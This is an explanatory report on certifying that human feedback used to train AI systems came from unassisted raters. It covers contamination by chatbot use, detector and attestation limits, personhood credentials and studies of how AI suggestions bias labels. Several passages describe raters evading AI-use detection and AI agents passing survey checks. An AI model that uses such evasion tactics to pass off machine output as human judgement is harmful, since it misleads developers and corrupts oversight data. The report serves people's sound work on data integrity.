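# Certifying that human feedback for AI training came from unassisted people

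## Why the origin of human feedback is in doubt

Feedback data consists of human judgements that developers use to train or test an AI system. A person might pick the better of two chatbot answers, score an answer from 1 to 5, or write the answer the chatbot should have given. Anyone a company pays or invites to do this is called a rater. Developers buy this work because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can recognise one. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introduction to the method, that a core reason the data works so well is that judging an answer is far easier than producing one.

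Some raters now have chatbots do the rating for them, so developers who pay for human opinions may receive a machine's instead. Several proposals aim to certify at the source that a judgement was unassisted, meaning that the rater had no help from an AI system while doing the task. They include personhood credentials (digital proof that the holder is a real person, without revealing their identity), computers that block other programs during a task, supervised sessions, and signed records of how a submission was produced.

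Developers mostly buy feedback through vendors. Lambert writes that a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and that the buyer expects to discard much of the early batches. The vendors find the raters, who are often freelancers, and pay varies widely. Harvard's Nieman Lab describes a freelance reporter who rates chatbot answers on the platform Outlier, mostly for $17 to $20 an hour, while Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* puts the rate on one OpenAI project above $50. *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* (2026), a blog post on training data, quotes a Guardian investigation in which a contractor rating Google's AI had to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. Such deadlines give raters a reason to use a chatbot to save time.

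### One comparison, from rater to reward model

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the technology site 404 Media, describes how raters work on an OpenAI project. The rater reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of replies from ChatGPT.

The simplest form of such work is a preference comparison, in which the rater chooses the better of two outputs. In an invented example, a tenant asks for an email to her landlord about a broken boiler. Reply A has five courteous paragraphs under headings. Reply B has three sentences: the heating failed on Monday, there is a baby in the flat, please send someone by Friday. The rater picks B, and the developer stores the prompt, both replies and the choice. Lambert notes that some early projects offered raters eight grades of preference but still reduced the answer to a binary signal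 for training.

That record goes into a reward model, a second model that learns to predict human ratings. For any prompt and reply it returns a number, r. In the usual set-up, the predicted chance that a rater prefers B depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the reward model, partway through its training, scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.7, which gives B a 0.38 probability of being chosen. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's actual choice. The rater chose B, so the penalty is 0.97, and the update raises B's score and lowers A's. Over many thousands of comparisons, the reward model learns patterns, perhaps that people with broken boilers want short emails. The developer then has the chatbot write new replies, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot towards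 whatever scores well. Nobody reads most of those replies, so the human input to the process is the raters' choices at the start.

Suppose the same rater instead pastes both replies into a chatbot and asks which is better. The chatbot picks A, which has headings and courtesies, and the rater clicks A. The penalty is only 0.47, and the update widens the lead that the reward model already gave A. The stored record has the same form as before.

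### What a copied label takes away

Much of the press coverage of this practice focuses on model collapse. In a 2024 paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described how models that train indiscriminately on model-generated text lose the rarer parts of the original distribution. Model collapse is probably an overstated account of what goes wrong with feedback data. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist, as relayed by HuffPost Greece, that collapse is a worst case and unlikely in the real world, since even 10 percent human data offsets it. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports that researchers believe a single outside data point could be enough.

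Copied labels do a different kind of harm, which a modest share of human data does not fix. Developers collect human judgements as an outside reference for correcting a system, and that reference is useful to the extent that its errors do not correlate with the system's. If a chatbot overrates long, polite replies, and raters consult a chatbot with the same weakness, their labels confirm the error. Buying more of these labels does not help, because their errors are all in the same direction and do not average out. A developer who uses the labels as a test overestimates how often the system agrees with people.

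Consulting a rival company's chatbot may not make a rater's feedback much more independent. *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* describes a 2026 study by Sil Hamilton and David Mimno of Cornell, who sampled 20,000 stories from four developers' chatbots and found the same eleven words, including names like Elias and jobs like lighthouse keeper, in more than 88 percent of them. Hamilton's explanation is that most models are related because developers train on text from one another's models. The overlap in stories makes it more plausible that the models also share errors of judgement when rating, but doesn't prove it.

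Undisclosed AI labels are a problem even though developers also use AI feedback on purpose. Lambert reports that many new teams skip human data altogether, and that the balance between human and AI preferences behind the latest models is unknown. AI labels can also be better than human ones on average, since a tired rater with ten minutes makes many mistakes. But a developer who chooses AI feedback knows which labels came from an AI, can pick the model that makes them, and can keep a human sample aside as a check. Undisclosed AI labels end up in that human sample and make it less reliable as a check. What matters is therefore the contamination rate, c, which is the share of supposedly human labels that came from an AI.

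### Raters' own accounts

The most direct recent evidence comes from people who do this work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and three contractors on OpenAI projects, whom 404 Media granted anonymity because they were not permitted to talk to the press. All three said the rules forbid reviewers to use AI. Two said people had lost their positions for doing so, and one contractor said this happened "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

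Two of the three contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires experts for AI training. A Mercor spokesperson replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. The statement doesn't contradict anything the contractors said, and it contains no figures. One contractor described "tons" of offenders, but some of the projects involve more than ten thousand people, so the share could be one percent or thirty.

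Matthew Sparkes had reported much the same in New Scientist in June 2026, also citing workers under assumed names. In HuffPost Greece's retelling, "Alice" says that every company she has worked for bans AI and tries to detect it, but she doubts any of them can stop it. She tells the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of machine prose and thinks only careless people get caught. "Bob" used AI against the rules, then was promoted to a post where he had to find others doing the same. His employer's software took random screenshots of workers' desktops, which he checked for a ChatGPT tab, a minimised window or a suspicious folder name. "Carol" was terrified of losing her income, so she began having a chatbot check her work against the guidelines, and later ran everything through one. She now uses one model to help write a scenario and another for the accompanying files.

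Most of these reports concern written work, where a chatbot saves the most effort, but an older one concerns rating. In a 2023 article that *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* quotes, Josh Dzieza interviewed a Kenyan annotator who ran accounts in several countries and was having ChatGPT score another chatbot's responses on seven criteria. The annotator got high marks for quality.

These accounts show that the practice exists at several companies and that vendors spend money policing it, but not how common it is. People who have broken a rule have some reason to say that everyone breaks it. Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who works entirely unassisted but rates at random or deliberately picks the worst output to sabotage the training.

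### Attempts to count

The best-known measurement dates back to June 2023, when Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, a dollar each to condense medical abstracts into about 100 words. They received 46 distinct summaries from 44 workers. They then trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT and on others that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. The classifier rated 21 of the 46 summaries, or 46 percent, as more likely synthetic than not, and 15, or 33 percent, as synthetic at a threshold of 98 percent probability. The sample is small, so the 95 percent intervals are wide, at 31 to 61 percent for the first estimate and 20 to 45 percent for the second.

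Keystroke logs gave some support to the classifier's labels. Workers had typed only five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five human. But the researchers chose the task because it is laborious for a person and trivial for a chatbot, and they say it is unclear how far the result extends to tasks that suit chatbots less well. Choosing between two boiler emails takes a person about a minute, so using a chatbot would save less time.

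A much larger study from April 2026, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, seems to point the other way. Andrew Gordon of Prolific, which recruits participants for online research, and his colleagues surveyed 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms, looking for AI agents, programs that complete a survey by themselves. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, which treats the samples as 13 companies, the study flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from twelve of them and around 16 percent of 400 from the thirteenth, Mechanical Turk. Even the flagged responses looked like the work of older, scripted bots. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots that the team ran through the survey did better than the human respondents on nearly every measure.

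The result depends on Prolific's detection tool. In a trial, it caught all 125 runs by five different agents and flagged none of 124 people. These figures are excellent, but the trial was small. Zero false alarms among 124 people is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4 percent, and catching five known agents does not establish how well the tool would detect another agent built to evade it. Outside researchers cannot check because Prolific withholds the tool from them. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who showed in 2025 that agents could pass survey checks, declined an invitation to join the study and objects that nobody can verify its claims without that access.

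He also pointed to Prolific's financial interest in the study. Prolific funded the work, employs two of the authors and once had a third as an adviser. It sells both access to participants and the checks. *The AI agent debate in online research*, an open letter by its chief executive (Bradley, 2026), cites the study in Prolific's favour, alongside a guarantee that pays customers twice the cost of any response in which an AI agent is detected. Prolific owes nothing under the guarantee if an agent escapes detection. None of this shows that the numbers are wrong, and an agroecologist who studies the integrity of survey data and had no part in the work told Retraction Watch that the study was rigorous.

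Other researchers report far higher figures. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6 and 41 percent of participants failed its AI tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from, compared with 2.4 percent of people tested in person. A failed test does not prove AI use, though, because a bored online participant may fail one that an attentive person in a laboratory would pass. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* comes from a team that had suspected bots in one of its own Prolific datasets because of response times and similar patterns, until another researcher convinced the team that such markers could not prove bots were present.

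Gordon's result and the contractors' stories can be reconciled because they concern different behaviour. Gordon's result concerns agents that replace the person, whereas the contractors describe raters who use a chatbot in another window. Those raters still move the mouse, read some of the text and type at a human pace, so a check for automated behaviour is unlikely to catch them. Gordon and colleagues also found people using language models on open-ended or difficult questions, at rates they call consistent with earlier work. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, puts reported use in text-heavy crowd work at close to a third.

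These estimates all come from surveys and summarising jobs. No study measured c for preference comparisons done under contract to an AI developer, where pay, vetting and the temptation to use AI differ. On the present evidence, full replacement by agents looks rare on most survey platforms, and consultation looks common wherever the task involves writing. The rate for plain comparisons could be almost anything below the rate for writing tasks.

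### Inspecting the text or recording the work

The obvious remedy is to discard feedback that looks machine-made, but general-purpose detectors missed much of the AI-written text in published tests, which are now old. GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had ChatGPT write, and OpenAI's own classifier of the time caught 26 percent of AI-written texts. Veselovsky and colleagues also built a classifier that was 99 percent accurate in testing, but it had learned the style of one chatbot answering one set of instructions. Alice's method of telling the chatbot to write differently exploits that limitation.

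Vendors now claim much better results. Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks* states that its check for AI-written answers is right for 98.7 percent of the responses it flags, and that it wrongly flags 0.6 percent of genuine responses. The false-alarm rate may well carry over to a new project, but the 98.7 percent cannot, because it depends on how common AI-written answers are. If the check catches nine in ten AI-written answers, about 98 percent of its flags are correct when 30 percent of submissions are AI-written, but only 60 percent are correct when 1 percent are. The other 40 percent of flags then fall on innocent people, and a contractor can lose the job over such an accusation.

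The managers of at least one OpenAI project seem to have reached the same conclusion. An internal document that Cox obtained forbids reviewers to use GPTZero or any similar tool because such tools are "not reliable". Reviewers must instead look for an overall pattern of repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously quick work. They also may not tell raters which signs gave them away, since raters who know the signs can avoid them.

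Preference comparisons pose a more basic problem because they contain no prose for a detector to analyze. Choosing one response over another reveals no writing style, and a rater who reads a chatbot's opinion and then writes a critique in her own words leaves little more evidence of AI help. However good detectors become, they can only find traces that are in the submission.

Quick completion, Bob's screenshots and the keystroke logs from 2023 are clues about how the work was done, unlike an overused dash, which is a clue in the finished text. Attestation builds on evidence about the work. An attestation is a checkable statement by a person, device or organisation that something is true of a submission. Its evidence has to be gathered before and during the task, because nobody can reconstruct from the finished label who logged in, what software the computer was running, which windows were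 open or how the text grew.

The terms attester, verifier and relying party come from computer security, where one machine has to show another that nobody has tampered with it. The attester produces evidence, the verifier checks it against a set of rules and issues a result, and the relying party accepts that result and acts on it. For feedback data, the relying party is the developer who buys the labels. In the boiler example, the rater's laptop could be the attester, signing a statement that only the labelling program ran between 10:02 and 10:04. The verifier would confirm that the signature belongs to a genuine device and that the program is an approved version. The developer would then decide whether the comparison is good enough for a test set, only for bulk training, or for neither.

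One company can easily be both attester and verifier. This happens when a vendor sells the labels, runs the monitoring software and reports that it finds no problems, and such a vendor loses revenue whenever it does report one. Westwood's complaint about Prolific's tool is about this arrangement. A developer who wants more than the seller's word needs either a verifier with nothing to gain from a clean result or evidence that the developer can check directly.

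## What a certificate can claim: human, unique, present, unassisted, independent

A developer who wants certified human feedback must decide what the certificate should cover. A vendor could honestly call a label "human-verified" because it once checked the rater's passport, because a supervisor watched the rater on camera, or because the rater's laptop blocked every chatbot. These checks support different claims, and a label that passes one check can fail another.

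Five claims matter for feedback data:

- Human: a living person, not a program, holds the account that submitted the label.
- Unique: that person holds no other account on the same project.
- Present: the account holder, not somebody else, was at the screen for this particular task.
- Unassisted: no AI system helped with the task between its opening and its submission.
- Independent: the errors in the judgement do not correlate with the errors of the AI system that the developer wants to train or check.

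The claims about the account follow the definition of a personhood credential proposed in *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024). An issuer, such as a government, gives each eligible person at most one credential, and the holder appears to each online service under a separate pseudonym. Since the limit applies to each issuer separately, uniqueness on a labelling project depends on which issuers the project accepts. Uniqueness guards against a Sybil attack, in which one party runs many accounts to pose as many people. Developers often have several raters label the same item and take the majority view, but five accounts run by one person supply the same opinion five times. The Kenyan annotator with accounts in several countries would fail the uniqueness test.

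Independence differs from the other four claims, which an observer with enough access could in principle witness, because a correlation can't be seen in a single label. Estimating it requires a batch of items with known answers, along with the rater's labels and the model's answers for those items. If the rater is wrong on a share h of the items and the model on a share m, independence means that both are wrong on a share h × m. With error rates of 20 percent each, that is 4 percent of items, and anything above that is shared error. The result holds only for the model tested, since the same labels could be independent of one company's chatbot and strongly correlated with another's.

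### Why an honest rater can still share the model's errors

A person can hold only one account and still have a script do the rating. She can also sit at the screen for every task and copy answers from a chatbot on her phone. So a label can come from a unique human who was present and still not be independent.

An unassisted rater's errors may not be independent of the model's. Suppose the rater in the boiler example works alone in an examination hall, with one account and no phone. She picks the five courteous paragraphs over the three plain sentences because they look like more effort. The model also overrates long, polite replies, perhaps because it learned from earlier raters with the same taste. Her label satisfies the other four claims, but its error still matches the model's. Raters may also have picked up an AI's preferences from months of using chatbots elsewhere.

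Unassisted people and a model can get many of the same questions wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave questions from nine collections to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people working without AI help. On the test questions, excluding one collection that was too easy for the model, the model was right 68.9 percent of the time and the majority human answer was right 49.9 percent of the time. The model was wrong and the majority answer right on only 8.9 percent of questions. These figures imply that the majority answer was right on about 29 percent of the questions the model got wrong, and about 60 percent of those it got right. If the errors were independent, both figures would be near 50 percent.

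The most likely explanation is that some questions are hard for everyone. Participants worked online, so a few may have consulted a chatbot anyway, but widespread copying would have brought the group's scores closer to the model's. A certificate of unassisted work can therefore remove copying as a cause of shared errors, but not shared difficulty or shared taste.

### Five hard cases

If a rater asks a chatbot for an answer and retypes it word for word, a log of her keystrokes would show a person typing. The claims that she is human, unique and present would still be true. The claim that she was unassisted would be false, and the claim that she was independent probably would be too.

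Suppose one of the boiler emails mentions an "implied repairing covenant", and the rater asks a chatbot only what that means. Strictly, she had help, so the unassisted claim fails. The independence claim mostly holds, because her judgement about the email is still her own and a legal dictionary would have served her equally well. But if the model misused the term and the chatbot's explanation contains the same mistake, she will miss the kind of error that the developer hired her to find.

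The effect of translation and grammar software depends on which text it changes. A grammar checker that corrects the spelling in a rater's written critique doesn't change her preference. A translator that she uses to read the two replies could soften a rude or clumsy tone before she sees it. Many such tools now run on language models, so a blanket ban on AI would rule out both uses. It would also most affect people working in a second language, whose opinions the developer may particularly want. In both cases the human, unique and present claims remain true and the unassisted claim is false on a strict reading, but only translating the replies puts the independence claim at much risk.

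A rater may also form a view, then have a chatbot write it up. Her choice between the replies is still independent if she made it before opening the chatbot. Her written critique may not be, since the chatbot might add reasons she never had.

The last rater lends her account to a friend, who does the work carefully and alone. The account holder is still a person with only one account, so the human and unique claims are literally true. The unassisted and independent claims are also true, but the present claim is false. The label may be excellent. But if the friend also has an account on the project, one person's judgment is counted twice, and if the developer chose the account holder because she is a nurse, it doesn't get the nurse's opinion it paid for.

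These cases suggest basing the rule on whether the AI's output could change which reply a rater prefers. A spelling correction cannot, an explanation of a term might, and a recommendation very probably will. That rule is hard to enforce, because a definition and a recommendation can come from the same chatbot window. A project could more practically ban outside AI altogether and build a dictionary and an approved grammar checker into the labelling program.

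### Who worded a comment and who supplied its judgement

The rater who has AI word her view raises the question of whether the point behind a sentence came from a person, an AI or both. Ordinary AI-text detectors do not address this question. Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) call it insight provenance in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* and study it in peer reviews of scientific papers, which resemble written critiques in feedback data but are longer and demand more expertise.

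The researchers started with 12,660 reviews, most of them written before chatbots were in common use, and had three language models produce reviews with different degrees of AI help. In one condition, the model paraphrased a complete human review. In another, it received the paper and three to five criticisms copied verbatim from a review, and expanded them into a full review. In a third, it wrote the review from the paper alone. For each AI-written sentence in the first two conditions, GPT-4o then judged whether the human source contained its point fully, partly or not at all.

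Paraphrasing kept most of the human judgement. Depending on the model, 82 to 91 percent of sentences made a point that was fully present in the original. Another 6 to 9 percent made a point with no basis in it, so even paraphrasing introduced some criticisms that the reviewer had not made. Expansion changed far more, with only 7 to 27 percent of sentences fully human in substance and 69 to 86 percent mixing the reviewer's point with new material. A full critique that a rater writes and has polished therefore probably keeps much more of the rater's judgement than a paragraph generated from "too long, bit cold". The exact shares depend on how GPT-4o classified the sentences, and the researchers simulated the collaboration instead of observing real reviewers.

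Whether a point came from a person or a model matters because the two drew on different information. GPT-4o classified 28.0 percent of human points as using knowledge from outside the paper, compared with 2.7 percent of AI points. About 83 percent of AI points were either generic to the field or already stated in the paper. If the same holds for feedback data, a critique whose points came from a chatbot lacks much of the outside knowledge that developers hire experts for.

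It is difficult to tell from the finished text who or what wrote it. The researchers' detector scored 92 to 94 out of 100 on the original sentences, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. After GPT-4o rewrote the AI-written sentences as short, plain statements, the scores fell to between 66 and 68. GPT-4o did not rewrite the purely human reviews, so some clues of style probably remained, and even the lower scores may be too high. A labelling program could get better evidence by storing the rater's choice and a few words of explanation before it opens any writing tool.

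### What suggestions do to labels

All of this assumes that help makes feedback worse, which is not obvious. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment, with preregistered hypotheses and 410 annotators, on how help affects labels. In the main task, annotators marked which of 20 themes appeared in 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccines and community support during the pandemic. Five people annotated each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

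A control group worked without suggestions. A second group saw GPT-4's labels listed after the excerpt as "suggested tags", a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth saw the labels already highlighted on the form. The human majority chose 40 percent of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and between 81 and 87 percent with them, depending on the format. Telling people that the tags came from AI therefore did little to preserve their independence. Unanimous agreement with a GPT-4 label rose from 8 percent to 38 percent when the form highlighted it in advance.

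The researchers then used each set of human labels to grade GPT-4, as a developer would when testing a model. They used F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when a model misses correct labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted majority and 0.79 against the majority that had seen its suggestions. Meta's Llama 3.1 went from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators saw its own suggestions. Both scores rose without any improvement in the models. Llama also scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, well above its 0.44 against unassisted people, which supports the suspicion that chatbots from different companies have limited independence from each other.

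Annotators weren't any faster with GPT-4's suggestions either. They took 54 seconds per excerpt without the suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though the assisted groups also had to rate how useful the suggestions were. The assisted groups reported more confidence in their answers, and failed simple comprehension checks about as often as annotators working alone.

These results may have arisen because annotators deferred to the machine, or because the list reminded them of themes they had overlooked among the 20. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the task is subjective and has no answer key. Either way, the assisted labels are useless for testing the model that made the suggestions.

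Studies that test people on known errors suggest that deference is at least part of the explanation. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI-suggested emissions figures taken from company reports. Participants let more wrong suggestions through when they had to correct each error they flagged. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, but people who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they thought an AI had given it.

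Shared advice can also make raters agree. In a feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique scored a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four scores are weak evidence, but they fit Schroeder's larger result. A vendor that measures quality by how often raters agree would mistake this agreement for an improvement.

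### The case for helping raters

The argument for allowing assistance is that few people can check every claim in a long answer about tax law without help, and a label that rewards a confident falsehood harms the model no matter who made the label.

The strongest evidence comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which people checked the accuracy of sentences written by the Gemini chatbot. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, and individual people on 75.1 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, people did better. For those sentences, the researchers varied what the AI showed the raters. Showing search results and quoted evidence, with no verdict, raised the raters' accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. The evidence helped when the AI's eventual verdict was right and did no measurable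 harm when that verdict was wrong. Using the AI's ratings for the easier sentences and the majority vote of evidence-assisted people for the rest brought overall accuracy to 91.3 percent, compared with 89.3 percent when the people were unassisted.

Help that also included the AI's reasoning and verdict was less successful. Raters who received it were 84 to 86 percent accurate when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong. Once the raters had more practice, evidence no longer helped them, and the full display, with verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate than they were alone.

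*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) also found that the form of help matters. People chose between two claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent when they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but did not improve when they questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one side. The single adviser resembles a rater's private chatbot, except that the researchers assigned it the wrong side half the time, and a chatbot should be right more often than that. Guessing would give 50 percent, so accuracy after reading the debate was only 7.6 points better than chance.

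Other studies are less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found no overall advantage for the simple forms of help they tested, although in one of their two studies, arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, 288 researchers tried to reproduce published social science. Teams with ChatGPT reproduced about as many results as unaided teams but found significantly fewer major coding errors.

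Xu and colleagues also tested help on questions where their model was unsure. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the model alone. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the suggestions were correct and did not rise significantly where they were wrong. Splitting questions into smaller parts helped with long reading passages but not with detecting deception. On this evidence, help can make raters more accurate, especially when it gives them material to check for themselves. There is much less evidence that it helps them catch errors made by the AI that is helping them.

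### Why training and auditing may need different rules

A developer buying labels for training mostly wants them to be accurate. If evidence from a search tool makes fact-checks more accurate, that gain may be worth some loss of independence, provided the developer knows which labels were made with help and what that help was. In an audit, the developer uses human labels to find a model's mistakes, so the result depends on how accurate raters are when the model is wrong.

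A rater's labels can become less independent of a model without becoming less accurate. In an invented example, a rater and a model each pick the better of two replies 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. Working alone, the rater catches 80 percent of the model's mistakes. Now suppose that on 30 percent of items, chosen at random, she copies a chatbot that makes the same errors as the model. Her accuracy is still 80 percent, so an ordinary quality check doesn't detect the copying. But she repeats all the model's mistakes on the copied items, so she now catches only 56 percent of its mistakes overall.

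The effect of assistance also depends on what the rater is judging. A good assistant can bring a rater closer to the right answer on a factual claim. But whether a tenant's email sounds too cold depends only on what people think, and Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition more accurate than AI on human preferences. A suggestion on such a question changes the opinion the developer is trying to measure, which is a reason to keep some preference data unassisted even for training.

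Unassisted audits miss errors that people cannot see on their own, however independent those people are. A sensible compromise is to have the rater commit to an answer alone, then show her evidence, let her revise her answer, and store both versions. The first gives the audit a judgement made without AI help, and the second shows which errors she could find with help. Earlier research that Jain and colleagues cite also found that deciding before seeing AI advice can reduce over-reliance on it.

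### How the proposals match the claims

The table below compares the four families of proposals. "Directly" means that a method produces evidence of the claim itself, and "partly" means that it rules out only some of the ways the claim could be false. For instance, a locked-down laptop blocks a chatbot in another window but not one on a phone. For unassisted work, every method is rated "partly" at best, because an AI could help by a route nobody was watching. The entries for independence reflect only that blocking, observing or recording chatbot use makes copying less likely. None of these methods compares a rater's errors with a model's, which requires items with known answers. The entry for credentials and uniqueness assumes that the project accepts credentials from only one issuer.

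| Proposal | Human | Unique | Present | Unassisted | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personhood credentials | Directly | Directly | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
| Locked-down environments | Partly | Not at all | Not at all | Partly | Partly |
| Supervised sessions | Directly | Partly | Directly | Partly | Partly |
| Signed records of the work | Partly | Not at all | Partly | Partly | Partly |

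## Personhood credentials: proving that a rater is one real person

A vendor can check who a rater is by asking for a selfie with a passport. However, AI tools can now fake such pictures, and the vendor ends up storing identity documents. With a personhood credential, the vendor would learn only that the rater is a real person who has not joined before. The design that Adler and colleagues proposed relies on AI systems being unable to show up in person or break modern cryptography.

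### How the credential works

A rater enrols once, by showing an issuer that she is a person it has not already enrolled. Her evidence has to trace back to a physical encounter, though not necessarily with the issuer. A passport will do, because she had to complete some steps in person to get it.

Her phone then creates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key. The issuer lets her add only one public key to its list of valid keys. The issuer can record that somebody has enrolled with her passport without recording which key is hers.

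When she signs up to a labelling platform, her phone proves that she holds a private key matching some public key on the list, without revealing which one. This is a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

A simpler proof, which Claus Schnorr published in 1989, shows how this is possible. It proves that someone knows the private key s behind a particular public key y, where y is the remainder when g^s is divided by a prime number p. With large numbers, nobody knows a practical way to work back from y to s. In a toy version with p = 23, g = 2 and s = 7, the public key is 13, because 2^7 is 128 and 128 leaves a remainder of 13. The exchange has four steps:

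1. The phone picks a random secret number, r = 3, and sends t = 2^3 = 8.
2. The platform replies with a random challenge, c = 4.
3. The phone sends z = r + c × s = 31, which it can shorten to 9 because the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.
4. The platform checks that g^z and t × y^c leave the same remainder. Both leave 6, so it accepts.

Someone who doesn't know s can prepare an answer to only one challenge in advance. That guess succeeds one time in 11 in this example, and almost never when the numbers are dozens of digits long. The platform can't work out s from z because it doesn't know r. A personhood credential needs a more complex proof that also hides which key on the list belongs to the rater.

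The platform still has to recognise her if she signs up twice. Her phone therefore also sends a number called a nullifier, which serves as her pseudonym on that platform:

n = H(private key, platform's name)

H is a one-way function, so it is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The phone proves that it computed n from the same private key. The rater gets the same n every time she visits this platform and a different n on every other platform. Adler and colleagues require that platforms be unable to connect her accounts even if they pool their records with the issuer's.

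### A banned rater tries to return

Suppose a rater called Rosa enrols with her passport and joins a labelling platform, LabelCo. Her phone sends the pseudonym 81c4, and LabelCo opens an account. Three weeks later a reviewer concludes that a chatbot wrote her critiques. LabelCo closes the account and puts 81c4 on a blocklist.

The next day Rosa comes back with a new email address, a second-hand laptop and her sister's bank details. LabelCo asks for a proof of personhood. Her private key and LabelCo's name produce 81c4 again, and the proof fails if she sends any other number.

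Rosa can still join a rival platform, where she has a different pseudonym and LabelCo cannot warn anyone about her. If she did cheat, this hurts the rival. But a reviewer can be wrong about who wrote a critique, and if Rosa is innocent, a ban she cannot evade is harsher, so it matters that the ban covers only one platform.

Rosa may still have ways back into LabelCo. If it accepts credentials from three issuers, she could get one from each and open three accounts. Adler and colleagues accept this drawback because they think a single issuer would have too much power over its users. She could also report her phone lost. If the issuer replaces her key, she gets a new pseudonym that isn't on the blocklist. Adler and colleagues warn that issuers who replace credentials too readily weaken their own limit on credentials per person.

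Short validity periods make a stolen credential useless sooner, but routine renewal would also end Rosa's ban if it created a fresh key and the system carried nothing over from the old one.

### Four ways to stop people enrolling twice

The cryptography limits each key to one account per platform. Whether each person has only one key depends on how the issuer checks people at enrolment.

**Government documents** could cover the most people. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identification, so several billion do. Passports with a chip are especially useful because a phone can read the chip and check the government's digital signature. *OpenAC* (Eagen, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) describes an anonymous credential designed to meet the requirements of the European Union's digital identity wallet. British Columbia already issues something close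 to a personhood credential.

The main error here is counting one person more than once, since someone with two nationalities can hold two passports. An issuer that accepts photos of documents will also accept forgeries. Documents that work online cover fewer people, because an estimated 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity for online transactions.

**Biometrics** identify people by a part of the body that differs from person to person. The largest scheme is World ID, which began as Worldcoin. An orb-shaped camera photographs a person's irises, and the system looks for a match among people already enrolled. World says that more than 18 million people now hold its proof, according to The Block's *World launches World ID suite for banks* (2026). That is three times the 6 million sign-ups it announced in July 2024, but growth has slowed, as the company's figure was already 17.9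 million in April, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). The Axios article also cites a Wall Street Journal figure of roughly 1.1 million users in North America, so a developer looking for American doctors or lawyers would find few with a World ID.

False matches become a bigger problem as the list grows. If the irises of two different people match by chance with probability f, a newcomer can expect about N × f false matches on a list of N people. With 18 million enrolled, keeping wrongful refusals below 1 percent requires f to be under about one in 1.8 billion. A stricter matching rule achieves this, but it also misses more people who try to enrol twice. These rates assume that everyone presents their real eyes to a machine that has not been tampered with. Adler and colleagues quote a warning from the US standards agency NIST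 that false-match rates do not account for spoofing.

With **vouching**, someone the system already trusts confirms that an acquaintance is a real person, who can later vouch for others. A friend's word is good evidence that a person exists but weaker evidence that she has enrolled only once, because her colleagues and her football club could each vouch for a different account. These schemes are small. Proof of Humanity, which combines vouching with a video, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022. Biometric Update's *First Person Credentials next solution in line to solve proof of personhood* describes a newer approach, in which people sign statements about their relationships that software can check. LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* includes a demonstration in which Alice seeks access to an open-source project by presenting a personhood credential and a statement from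 Bob confirming that she is a contributor.

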